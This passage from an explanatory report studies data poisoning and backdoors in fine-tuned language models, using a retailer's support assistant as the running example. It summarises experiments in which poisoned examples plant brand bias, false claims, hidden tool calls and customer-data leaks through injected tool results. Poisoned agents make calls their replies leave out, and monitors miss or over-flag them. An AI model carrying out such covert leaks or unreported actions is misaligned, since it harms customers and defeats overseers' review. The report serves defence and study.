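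The poisoned Alpaca seems to have absorbed most of that slant. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the poisoned responses. When the researchers explicitly told that model to be negative, it was negative in 44% of its answers on Biden, 76.5% on OpenAI and 34% on abortion. The poisoned Alpaca came within five points of those rates on all three topics without any such instruction. If the same holds elsewhere, the slant in the examples limits how slanted the model becomes. The attacker's instruction asked for a subtle shift where appropriate, so many of the poisoned responses were probably mild. A contractor who recommends the same plan in all 200 conversations could slant a model further.

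### Praise, quality and neighbouring topics

Praise is closer than criticism to what a dishonest salesperson wants, and it was easier to plant on all three topics when measured as a share of the possible increase. On Biden, the clean model already gave positive answers to 82.5% of the questions, which left room for a rise of 17.5 points. The poison added only 10.5 points, but that was 60% of the possible increase, compared with 44.5% for the negative attack. Praise also led by 83% to 70% on OpenAI and by 58% to 24% on abortion. *Best-of-Venom* also found that negative opinions are generally harder to plant.

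A support assistant probably scores high on positive tone even before poisoning, because companies train their assistants to be pleasant about what they sell. If someone poisoned the assistant to praise one plan, its tone score would therefore rise very little, even if the poisoning worked completely. It would be more informative to measure how often the assistant picks that plan over the others.

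Yan and colleagues suggest that the topics differ because the base model was trained on more text about some than others. Abortion has long been controversial, so the training data included plenty of text about it, while OpenAI was fairly new. Their hypothesis is that opinions are easier to override when the model has been trained on less text about the topic. The large effect for the fictional shop fits this hypothesis.

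The quality of answers to general questions barely changed, from 5.1 out of 10 before the negative attacks to between 5.0 and 5.2 after them. On the poisoned topics, the average quality rating GPT-4 gave dropped from 7.3 to 5.3 for answers about Biden and from 7.0 to 4.4 for answers about OpenAI. People may be worse than a grading model at spotting the bias. Yan and colleagues read the answers themselves and found it hard to identify without looking things up.

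The poisoning also mostly affected the topic it targeted. The model poisoned against Biden was negative about Kamala Harris in 1.5% of answers, up from zero, and its rate of negative answers about Donald Trump changed by half a percentage point. The effect spread most from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, where negative answers rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. If poisoning about protection plans is equally narrow, a tester who asks only about washing machines will learn almost nothing about how the assistant treats those plans.

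Just 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, raised the share of negative answers on Biden from 0% to 26%. With 52 examples, it reached about 40%. The effect levelled off at 1% of the data, and doubling that to 1,040 examples added nothing. Yan and colleagues attribute the plateau to test questions for which a negative answer would be a poor response, such as which president Biden served under or what he achieved. The same thing could happen in a test of the retailer's assistant. If 40% of the questions about plans ask how to make a claim, an assistant that steers customers at every opportunity would still steer them in only about 60% of its answers.

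### Recommending one brand in a category

The experiment closest to the retailer's problem is the brand recommendation test in *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025). The trigger was an ordinary subject, fast food, and the planted behaviour was to recommend McDonald's. The researchers mixed 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones from the Alpaca collection and fine-tuned three open models. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on poisoned data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The table shows the attack success rate.

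| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 61% | 46% | 31% | 47% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 66% | 74% | 63% | no result given |
| 100 | 9.1% | 89% | 93% | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 16.7% | 96% | 94% | 95% | 99% |

GPT-4o was tested only with 200 poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data, and it recommended the brand 99.85% of the time. The poisoning rates in the table follow this report's definition. Li and colleagues give the highest rate as 20% because they divide the 200 poisoned examples by the 1,000 clean ones.

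The 61% rate in the first row may overstate the effect of poisoning, because McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food and the main results include no rate for an unpoisoned model. If the unpoisoned Llama-3.1 already named McDonald's half the time, the ten poisoned examples added about 11 points. If it never did, they added about 61.

Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 200 raised the rate by 35 points on Llama-3.1, 48 on Mistral and 64 on Qwen. Only the additional poisoned examples can account for these increases, which can be calculated without the missing baseline. They are the strongest evidence in the four studies that poisoned examples can change which brand a model recommends.

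The retailer in effect also planted 200 steered conversations in its data, but it should not expect the experiment's 95%. Its other 9,800 conversations include 100 honest ones about plans. The experiment's 1,000 clean examples were general questions, and probably very few were about fast food, so little in the training data countered the poisoned examples. How much honest conversations help depends on their share of the conversations on the same topic.

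*AutoBackdoor* introduced a new way to produce the examples, in which an AI agent proposed the trigger, wrote the conversations, checked its own work and started the training. With 100 examples on Llama-3.1, this took about 21 minutes and cost roughly 30 cents. The examples were not clearly more effective than those from four older methods, as all five methods scored between 95% and 99% with 200 examples on Llama-3.1. But the agent's examples looked more natural. A GPT-4 judge that caught nearly all of the crudest examples flagged only 5% to 8% of the agent's. A dishonest contractor could therefore produce 200 plausible conversations with little work.

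In another test, Li and colleagues poisoned a model that reviews scientific papers to make it recommend acceptance. This was much harder, and even with half of the training examples poisoned, the attack worked at most 56% of the time. They suspect that the length of the papers diluted the trigger. If they are right, a long chat history and several retrieved pages might weaken a trigger in a support chat in the same way. They did not test this, and a customer's direct question about plans may be hard to dilute.

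### Larger and newer models

The results don't suggest that a bigger base model solves the problem. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, the larger OPT models were more susceptible. Yan and colleagues found little difference between 7 and 13 billion parameters when they retrained all the weights. They also tested models of up to 65 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and takes less computation. There, negative answers on Biden rose from 33% in the smallest model to 40.5% in the largest, and those on abortion rose from 16% to 28%.

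Fu and colleagues found that larger models were sometimes more susceptible and sometimes less. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant than the smaller one, though neither was very susceptible.

Newer models have not been reliably more resistant to poisoning. Llama-2-7B resisted brand mentions better than the first Llama and OPT at poisoning rates up to 5%, which Shu and colleagues took as a sign that more recent models were more robust. In later experiments, however, Llama-3-8b named Tesla and Starbucks in nearly all its triggered answers after poisoned supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4o recommended McDonald's almost every time. These experiments differ in trigger, brand and amount of poisoned data,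 so they don't show that models became easier to poison, but they make it unwise to assume that newer models will be more resistant.

Commercial models that a company can train only through the supplier's service can also be poisoned. In earlier work, Yan and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service, and the share of its answers about Biden that were negative rose from 0.5% to 29%. However, all the models that the four studies tested on brands or opinions were released in 2024 or earlier, so the rates could be higher or lower for a base model chosen in 2026.

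### From a recommendation to an offer

A biased recommendation may lead customers to buy a plan that suits them badly, but the plan exists and the price is correct. An unapproved offer, such as half price until Friday or a refund after the returns period has ended, forces the company to either honour the promise or disappoint the customer. The table lists the outcomes in order of how close they come to forcing that choice.

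| Outcome | What it would look like at the retailer | Nearest measurement in the four studies |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The assistant names the plan | Answers that name McDonald's, Tesla or Starbucks |
| Tone | The assistant praises the plan | Positive and negative answers about Biden, OpenAI and abortion |
| Recommendation | The assistant tells a customer to choose the plan | McDonald's as the recommendation when fast food comes up |
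| False statement | The assistant claims that the plan covers accidental damage when it doesn't | A claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company |
| Offer | The assistant promises a discount or refund that nobody approved | None |

The last row is empty, so any estimate for offers has to come from the other rows. The most useful is the fourth, where Li and colleagues planted the false claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company, which contradicts what the base model had learned. With 100 poisoned examples, the claim appeared in 95% of the relevant answers from Llama-3.1, all of those from Mistral and 44% of those from Qwen-2.5. With ten examples, the rates were 25%, 61% and 13%. The missing baseline matters less here because an unpoisoned model is unlikely to call McDonald's an AI company.

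A discount might be even easier to plant, because a base model has no prior knowledge of the retailer's prices, whereas prior knowledge weakened Hillel and colleagues' attack on open questions. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects.

The model also has to reproduce an offer exactly, or at least its numbers, because a discount code with one wrong character is useless. There is some evidence that models can learn to do this. OPT reproduced the video link exactly, as described above. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to insert a fixed, pointless line of code into Python programs, and with 520 poisoned examples it did so in 39.6% of its answers. The line began to appear only at a dose of 0.5%, or about 260 examples, ten times the number that had already shifted the tone of answers on Biden. The researchers think an insertion unrelated to the question is harder to learn. A discount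 is related to a question about price, so it may be easier to learn than the line of code.

A planted offer is less likely to work in a real assistant than a steered recommendation. The retailer's software adds the current price list and refund policy to the input, and a false discount would contradict them, whereas a favoured plan is on the list at its proper price. The brand and opinion experiments included no document that conflicted with the planted answer, so they cannot show whether the model would follow the document or its training. An attacker might also want the assistant to make the offer only to certain customers, which would mean training it on when to make the offer as well as what to promise.

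The evidence that poisoned examples can steer recommendations is considerably stronger than the evidence that they can produce unapproved offers. Researchers have directly produced steered recommendations in several models with a realistic trigger. For unapproved offers, they have only shown separately that poisoning can produce a false statement, a fixed string and a response to a trigger. All four studies examined only the text of the answers and did not measure whether anyone would buy the plan or claim the refund. A model that can only write text can promise money without being able to pay it out.

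## Poisoned customer-service agents that can call tools

Many support assistants can now call tools as well as write replies. The retailer might connect its assistant to the order system to let it look up a parcel, change an address or issue a refund without waiting for an employee. If poisoned examples have taught the assistant to grant refunds it shouldn't, the company may lose the money before anyone there reads the conversation.

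### From recorded replies to recorded actions

A language model produces only text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and gives its inputs, such as an order number and an amount. The company's software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another call or a reply. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent, a word that support departments also use for their human staff.

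Each training example for such an assistant records a whole case: the customer's messages, the tools' results, and the calls and replies the model should write in response. During fine-tuning, the model learns to make a refund call in the same way it learns to write a polite phrase. To poison a record, an attacker only needs to add one input and the call they want the model to make in response. The rest of the record, including the reply to the customer, can stay unchanged.

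When an agent can call tools, the trigger can sit in a tool's result, which the customer never sees. The agent can also make the call that the attacker trained into it and still solve the customer's problem correctly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack that made agents call untrusted services on the way to a correct answer, so checking only the final answers would not have revealed it.

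### A simulated shop for testing

Much of the evidence on customer service comes from *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In this test, a language model plays a customer with a goal, and the assistant has to help by using tools while following a written company policy. According to *CAST* (2026), the retail part has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Seven of its 15 tools can change the database, and its 115 test tasks include cancellations, returns, exchanges and address changes.

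At the end of a conversation, the test compares the shop's database with the state that correct handling would have produced. It also checks whether the assistant gave the customer any required confirmation, such as a price to pay, as *Counsel* (2026) explains. *J-tau* (2026) notes that some of the test's tasks are unsolvable or have no single correct outcome. These faults lower confidence in any one score, but they matter less when researchers compare a poisoned model with a clean one on the same tasks.

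Grading depends on the state of the shop's database, so a conversation can still count as a success if the assistant sends a customer's details to an outside server, which leaves the database unchanged. An unearned refund would change the database, and the assistant would fail the task. The main retail experiment planted a leak, which this test is badly suited to detect.

### Planting a data leak in retail records

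Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested how easily poisoned records could cause such a leak. Most of them work at ServiceNow, a business-software company that sells AI agents. They first collected unpoisoned records by having a large model, Qwen-2.5-72B, handle 500 training tasks ten times each, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They kept only the successful conversations, about 4,000 in all.

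The researchers then added poisoned examples, in which a tool's result contained harmless-looking text that served as the trigger. The assistant in these examples sent the customer's name, address, order numbers and partial payment details to an outside server, and then finished the customer's request. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller Qwen-2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and ran each three times on the 115 test tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed and how often it leaked the data when the trigger was present.

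| Training records | 3B: tasks completed | 3B: data leaked | 7B: tasks completed | 7B: data leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 9.0% | no result given | 22.6% | no result given |
| Honest only | 36.8% | no result given | 41.7% | no result given |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

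With 5% of the records poisoned, about 200 in total, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked almost every time. The paper's headline figure is a leak rate of over 80% with as few as 2% of the records poisoned, but that figure is given without a model or setting, so the 5% result is a better guide for a shop.

All six poisoned models in Boisvert and colleagues' study completed fewer tasks than the same model fine-tuned on honest records, by 2 to 7 percentage points. Each completion rate is based on 345 conversations and has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so none of the six gaps is convincing alone, although all are in the same direction. Boisvert and colleagues instead stress that the poisoned models completed more tasks than the "clean baselines", which would make the poison look like an improvement, but those baselines are the model before any fine-tuning.

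The warning still holds in a weaker form. A retailer normally has no matching model trained on clean data to compare against, so it would see task completion rise from 23% to 35% after fine-tuning and conclude that the training had worked.

The retail-trained models also leaked data on airline tasks when the trigger was present. At the 5% poisoning rate, the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 82% of these tasks and the smaller model in only 1%, though the smaller model's figure rose to 55% at the 50% rate. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a planted opinion mostly stayed confined to its topic. The difference is probably because a fixed passage of text can appear in any conversation, whereas an opinion tied to a topic is triggered only when that topic comes up. A retailer that finds a planted action in its returns conversations should therefore also check assistants that use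 the same model for other work.

### Tampered tools

An attacker can get poisoned records into a training file without having access to it. Companies often collect records by letting a strong "teacher" model handle cases and saving what it does. Boisvert and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls one of the teacher's tools. The tool appeared to log compliance checks, but its results contained instructions to send the customer's personal details elsewhere. The teacher followed the instructions. This kind of attack is called indirect prompt injection.

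About 200 of the 4,000 retail records (5%) contained the bad action. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on them leaked data in every test with the trigger present. It completed 43.8% of its tasks, about as many as the model trained on clean records. In a similar experiment with a web-browsing agent, hidden text on web pages contaminated 2.3% of the records, and the resulting model leaked the user's request 92% of the time.

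Prompt injection usually stops working once someone cleans up the tool or the page. Here, a second model learned the injected behavior from the saved records, and the behavior would remain in its weights after the repair. The usual quality check doesn't filter out these records, because developers keep conversations in which the teacher solved the customer's problem, and the teacher did solve it in these. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin make this point about the web version of the attack in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*.

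The retailer is exposed through the tools that other firms run, such as a courier's tracking service. In this experiment, the planted call passed the customer's name, address and email to a function whose name suggested routine compliance logging. A list of every function in the recorded calls, with the customer data each one received, would have included this function. Because its name sounded legitimate, the person reading the list would also have to know whether the company had approved sending those details there. General data filters also have limits, but such a list is easy to make.

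### Base models that already contain the behaviour

Boisvert and colleagues also tested what happens when a company unknowingly starts from a poisoned model and fine-tunes it on clean data. They took models trained on data that was 50% poisoned and fine-tuned them on up to 5,000 clean examples. Only 70 were airline conversations, and the rest came from a public collection of tool-use examples. The leak rate on 25 airline tasks stayed above 90%.

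This cleaning was fairly gentle. When the researchers retrained all the weights, they used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, one tenth of that used to plant the leak. A company that trains harder might remove more of it. But clean data contains no examples in which the trigger appears and the assistant behaves normally, so nothing in it directly contradicts the planted rule.

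*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found similar persistence when the poisoning happened earlier, during pretraining. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train a model from scratch so that it would run a malicious command when used as a command-line agent. The behaviour survived later fine-tuning, training on preference data and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary part of the user's request, but only 10% of the time when it was a rare string placed in an unrelated task.

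The retail experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Boisvert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would probably not have removed the leak, because a model that leaks data still earns its reward if it completes the task. The pretraining result supports their argument. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes an attacker who uses reinforcement learning to restore a coding agent's normal performance after the backdoor is in place. Reinforcement learning could make the refund problem worse if the retailer rewards its assistant for satisfied customers, because an unearned refund will probably score very well.

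### How the safeguards performed

LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian are guardrail models, separate models that read text and flag whatever looks dangerous. When tested as filters on the training records, they flagged poisoned records about as often as clean ones, or less often. When used to guard the 7-billion-parameter retail model in operation, trained at the 50% rate, neither prevented any leaks. False alarms were rare, at 0.3% to 3.2% of retail tasks in the reported runs.

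A third safeguard, Watch the Weights, looks for unusual patterns inside the model as it runs. It caught every leak but also flagged 97% of the innocent τ-bench tasks. If one conversation in 1,000 contained the trigger, the retailer would get about 970 alarms for every 1,000 conversations, only one of them real. Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to calibration, because the method's baseline for normal activity came mostly from general tool-use examples and was then applied to airline customer conversations. Calibrating it on the company's own conversations might help, but they give no figures for that.

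They also asked three versions of GPT-5 to judge the agent's actions.

| Judge | τ-bench: leaks caught | τ-bench: innocent actions flagged | Web browsing: leaks caught | Web browsing: innocent actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 87.5% | 59.3% | 89.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 89.2% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini was perfect on web browsing, but in τ-bench's simulated customer-service work it flagged most innocent actions and no leaks. The researchers attribute the difference to context, since sending data to a server is sometimes part of the job. That surely explains part of it, but the judges also had different instructions. Only the web-browsing instructions listed attempts to smuggle data out among the things to look for. Neither set included a check of whether the tool call served the customer's request. The poor τ-bench results are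 therefore weak evidence against a judge with better instructions.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks tool calls in two steps. A small classifier grades each call before it runs. If it marks a call as critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the request warrants the call. On 10,007 calls from software-engineering work, the monitor caught every planted call and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, 1,000 legitimate calls a day would produce about 17 false alarms.

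The perfect detection rate was measured on only one planted command, repeated in many conversations. The command sent data to an outside store, so the classifier could recognise it as dangerous from the call alone. A call for an unearned refund looks exactly like a call for an earned one, so detection would depend almost entirely on the judge, which would need the returns policy and the delivery date.

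### Calls that the reply leaves out

Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a company that reviews only its assistant's replies could miss a harmful tool call. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters to make a tool call that sent out the user's credentials once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year. The models did so on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger present. Under the standard setting, in which a model always picks the most likely next token, no reply mentioned the call. The unmodified base model mentioned the same call and its result in over 90% of its replies when they were included in its input.

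Each poisoned example was a copy of an honest conversation with one call added and the original reply left unchanged. Because that reply didn't mention the added call, the models learned to make the call without mentioning it, even though nobody had deliberately trained them to hide it. In 95% to 97% of cases, they also made the legitimate call that the user wanted.

A supervisor who reviews the retailer's assistant by reading chat transcripts would miss a planted tool call of this kind. Instead of relying on the assistant's own account of what it did, the retailer needs the software that runs the tools to log every call, and someone has to compare that log with what customers asked for.

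Planting this behaviour took at least 750 poisoned examples, compared with about 200 for the leak in the 7-billion-parameter retail model. The experiments used different actions, triggers and training methods, so a number of poisoned examples that is safe in one may not be safe in another.

### From a data leak to an unauthorised refund

None of these experiments planted an unauthorised refund or discount. The nearest evidence comes from *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the retail study. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to carry out seven harmful actions in simulated workplaces, including transferring money and changing a password at a bank. The planted actions succeeded almost every time with the trigger and almost never without it. An action counted as successful only if it changed the simulated environment,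 so promising a transfer was not enough. Some triggers were ordinary circumstances that many honest customers would share, such as the language of a message.

That makes a planted refund quite credible, and in some ways it should be easier to plant than a leak. A tool call works only if the company's software offers the function. The retailer can give its assistant no way to send data to an arbitrary address, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft's measures include restricting outbound network traffic. But a returns assistant needs its refund function. Its legitimate training records already contain many refund calls with the right format, order number and amount, so an attacker would only have to change when the assistant makes one.

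Honest records could also weaken the attack. In the retail experiment, the trigger was a passage the attacker had added, so presumably no honest record contained it and the local share was 100%. If an attacker wanted the assistant to refund every late return, the poisoned examples would conflict with all the recorded conversations in which it correctly refused. Nobody has measured how many such refusals would prevent the planted refund.

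The laboratory conditions also differ from those in a real shop. The fine-tuned retail models completed only 30% to 44% of their tasks, and few companies would let such an assistant handle refunds. A language model played the customers, and the researchers put the trigger into the tool's result themselves. A real attacker would have to find a way to insert it, perhaps through a field in a customer account that the lookup tool returns. Better models may not be safer. The larger retail model was easier to poison at the 5% rate, and the attack in the pretraining study also grew stronger with model size.

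Unlike a leak, a refund leaves a record in the retailer's accounts. If the retailer allows refunds for 30 days after delivery, it can search for any issued later without reading the chats. A limit in the payment software, outside the model, can also cap the loss from each tool call. Discounts are harder to audit because staff often grant them as goodwill and the order record may show only a lower price. Before letting an assistant grant discounts, the retailer should therefore require a reason code and an approved maximum for each one, so that it can identify unapproved discounts.

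## How many poisoned examples are enough, and why

Ten poisoned examples were enough to plant a false claim about McDonald's in some models' answers, while planting a hidden tool call took at least 750. Whether there is a percentage of bad data that a company can safely tolerate depends mainly on what triggers the planted behaviour, and the loss formula that fine-tuning minimises shows why.

### What the loss formula predicts

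Suppose the training data contain p poisoned examples on a topic, all of which steer the customer, and c clean examples on the same topic, none of which do. Let q be the probability that the trained model steers a customer who raises the topic. If each response is simply a choice between steering and not steering, every poisoned example adds −log q to the loss and every clean one adds −log(1−q). The topic's part of the loss is then

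$$L(q) = -\big(p \log q + c \log(1-q)\big)$$

It is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{p}{q} + \frac{c}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{p}{p+c}$$

This is the local share. It does not depend on the total size of the training set, because examples on other topics add only terms that do not contain q. The table applies the result to the retailer's 200 steered conversations.

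| Training data | Poisoning rate | Predicted steering probability |
|---|---|---|
| The original 10,000 conversations, 300 of them about plans | 2% | 67% |
| The same, plus 90,000 conversations on other subjects | 0.2% | 67% |
| The original 10,000, plus 1,700 clean conversations about plans | 1.7% | 10% |

The 90,000 extra conversations cut the poisoning rate to a tenth of what it was but don't reduce the steering. The 1,700 conversations about plans cut the steering from two thirds to a tenth, even though they hardly change the poisoning rate.

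Honest agents will sometimes recommend the favoured plan too. If they do so in a fraction b of the clean conversations, q becomes b plus the local share times (1−b). With b at one third, training on the original data would make the assistant recommend the plan to 78% of customers instead of 33%. With the 1,700 clean conversations the retailer added, it would recommend the plan to 40%.

The derivation assumes that training continues until q reaches its best value, and that examples on one topic don't affect another. Neither is quite true. Companies usually stop after a few passes through the data, and poisoned answers to unrelated questions did shift opinions about OpenAI in experiments by Yan and colleagues. The result is also a probability, so it describes an assistant that varies its wording at random. If the software always picks the most likely answer, it could steer every customer when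 the probability is 67% and none when it is 10%.

### How often training meets a poisoned example

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights once per batch, a small group of examples that it processes together. With batches of 32 in random order and a poisoning rate of 2%, the share of batches with at least one poisoned example is

$$1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$$

Adding unrelated data lowers the share of training steps that include poison, but not their number. One pass through the retailer's 10,000 conversations takes 313 steps, and about 149 of them include poison. With the 90,000 extra conversations, only 6% of steps would include any, but there would be ten times as many steps. The number with poison would rise to about 194, because the same 200 examples would share batches less often.

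When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model had to see more of them before the attack worked. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, but leave this for others to test.

### A hundredfold more clean data

Souly and colleagues also tested whether adding clean data weakens the attack. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. The training data mixed harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger phrase with a compliant answer. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

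They got a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The attack success rate passed 80% once the training set included 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

In the largest experiment of one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made the models produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

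The simple formula correctly predicts that the total size of the dataset hardly matters, but it gets the minimum number of poisoned examples wrong. Every example with the hidden phrase is poisoned, so c is zero and the formula gives a q of 100% even with one poisoned example, whereas the language models needed dozens or hundreds. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* that a single example can be enough for some very simple models (linear regression, linear classification and small two-layer networks).

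The fine-tuning experiments also don't answer the retailer's main question, which is what happens when honest examples contain the trigger and show the right behaviour, as the 1,700 clean conversations about plans would. Souly and colleagues always included as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, but none of the refused requests contained the trigger. Their finding that extra clean data gives little protection is therefore not a reason for a retailer to avoid adding honest examples on the steered topic.

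### Why too few examples do almost nothing

A model starts fine-tuning with habits from its earlier training, and it may take many small adjustments to overcome them. A rough calculation shows how this can look like a threshold. Training works on the log-odds of an answer rather than directly on its probability:

$$z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The slope of −log q with respect to z is −(1−q), so a step on one poisoned example raises z by about s(1−q), where s is the step size. Suppose q starts at one in 1,000 and s is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration. Then q is only about 5% after 40 poisoned examples, but reaches about 51% after 80 and 79% after 120. Someone who tried 40 examples would probably conclude that the attack had failed.

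The number of examples needed depends heavily on how often the base model already gives the target answer. If it does so a third of the time, about 12 examples raise that to 50%. This is one reason to expect that steering customers towards a plan the assistant already recommends takes fewer examples than planting an offer it would never make.

By this calculation, larger steps should reduce the number of examples needed, and they did in GPT-3.5-turbo. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate setting sixteenfold on a set of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. The calculation predicts a much steeper fall, so it only roughly describes what happens in a real model. Still, changing the learning-rate setting had a larger effect than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

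The order of the data matters too. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. Twenty examples could plant the backdoor if they came at the start but not if they came at the end, where 100 or more were enough. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this difference. If the learning rate shrank towards zero during training, as it does in many standard recipes, poison at the end had little effect. One company can therefore infer very little from the number of poisoned examples that another company's training can withstand.

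Chance also affects the result near the threshold. Pallakonda and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the hidden tool call as planted if it appeared on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and runs commonly reached it only from about 1,000. Four runs that differed only in their random seed made the call on 23% to 99.7% of requests with the trigger, although their final training losses were almost identical. If the retailer fine-tunes once and finds nothing wrong, the same data could still plant the behaviour the next time it trains.

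Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for Llama:

$$A = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\,p}}$$

An attack success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. The required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training set's size, so in practice it hardly grows at all.

The formula is better evidence for this trend than for the exact numbers. The equivalent formula for GPT-3.5-turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples, but the experiments behind it needed 50 to 90. The researchers warn that small changes to the data can change the formula.

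### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Their simplest experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch and trained again, the share rose to 60.5%.

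In the first training set, the patch and the shape of the digits always occurred together, so either could explain the label 7. The clean images ruled out the shape, so only the patch could explain the label.

The same thing happened in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user with a particular name. The lists it wrote contained no German words. Another copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users by a model without the German instruction. The model fine-tuned on this mix answered in German 72% of the time when the request contained the name, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

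A higher poisoning rate can weaken an attack. In sets of 30,000 lists, German answers were most common when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and they disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model in which the trained model pays a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. In slightly different notation, the share of the planted behaviour that appears with the trigger is

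$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{k}{p} + \dfrac{k}{a + m u}}$$

Here p is again the number of poisoned examples, and u is the number of clean examples without the trigger. The factor m ranges from 0, if those clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, if they involve the same task. The constants k and a express the original model's pull as a number of examples, k for the trigger and a for the task. With the researchers' illustrative values of 1,500 for k and 50 for a, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 clean examples for the same task are added.

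When the supply of matching clean data is unlimited, the formula becomes p/(p+k). This has the same form as p/(p+c), so the original model's resistance works like k imaginary clean examples that contain the trigger. This resistance, which the first calculation left out, explains why an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples even if no real example competes with them. With 50 poisoned examples, S stays near 3% however much clean data the company adds. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B began to answer in German at about 500 poisoned lists.

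The formula cannot explain why 50,000 poisoned lists taught Gemma-3-4b-it to answer in German without any clean data. The language experiments used only two small models, and the poison in the main experiments did not openly show the behaviour it planted. Poison that openly steers a recommendation may not need clean data to work. Still, if the retailer trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone, the test may reveal nothing, even if the same batch plants a backdoor once it is mixed with the rest of the data.

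The effect of a clean conversation therefore depends on what it shares with the poisoned examples. An honest conversation about plans works against the steering because it contains the same trigger. Suppose instead that the attacker planted examples that grant late refunds to customers who use a hidden phrase. A conversation in which the assistant correctly refuses a late refund doesn't contain the phrase, so it doesn't contradict the planted rule, and it may even help the model learn that the phrase makes the difference. A conversation about a lost parcel probably has little effect on either attack.

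### How a model infers a rule from examples

The 200 steered conversations can teach the model to favour one plan because that preference is what they have in common. Suppose that each example i pushes the weights by a common amount g, which favours the plan, plus an amount e_i that reflects details such as the customer's name and appliance. Over p examples, the total push is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} (g + e_i) = p\,g + \sum_{i=1}^{p} e_i$$

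The common part grows in proportion to p. If the details vary independently, they largely cancel out, and their sum grows only with the square root of p. After 100 examples, the common part has grown a hundredfold and the sum of the details only about tenfold. This is a simplification, since g and e_i change as the model learns, but it shows why many different conversations can teach a general preference. It also shows why deleting duplicate conversations doesn't help if the steered ones all differ.

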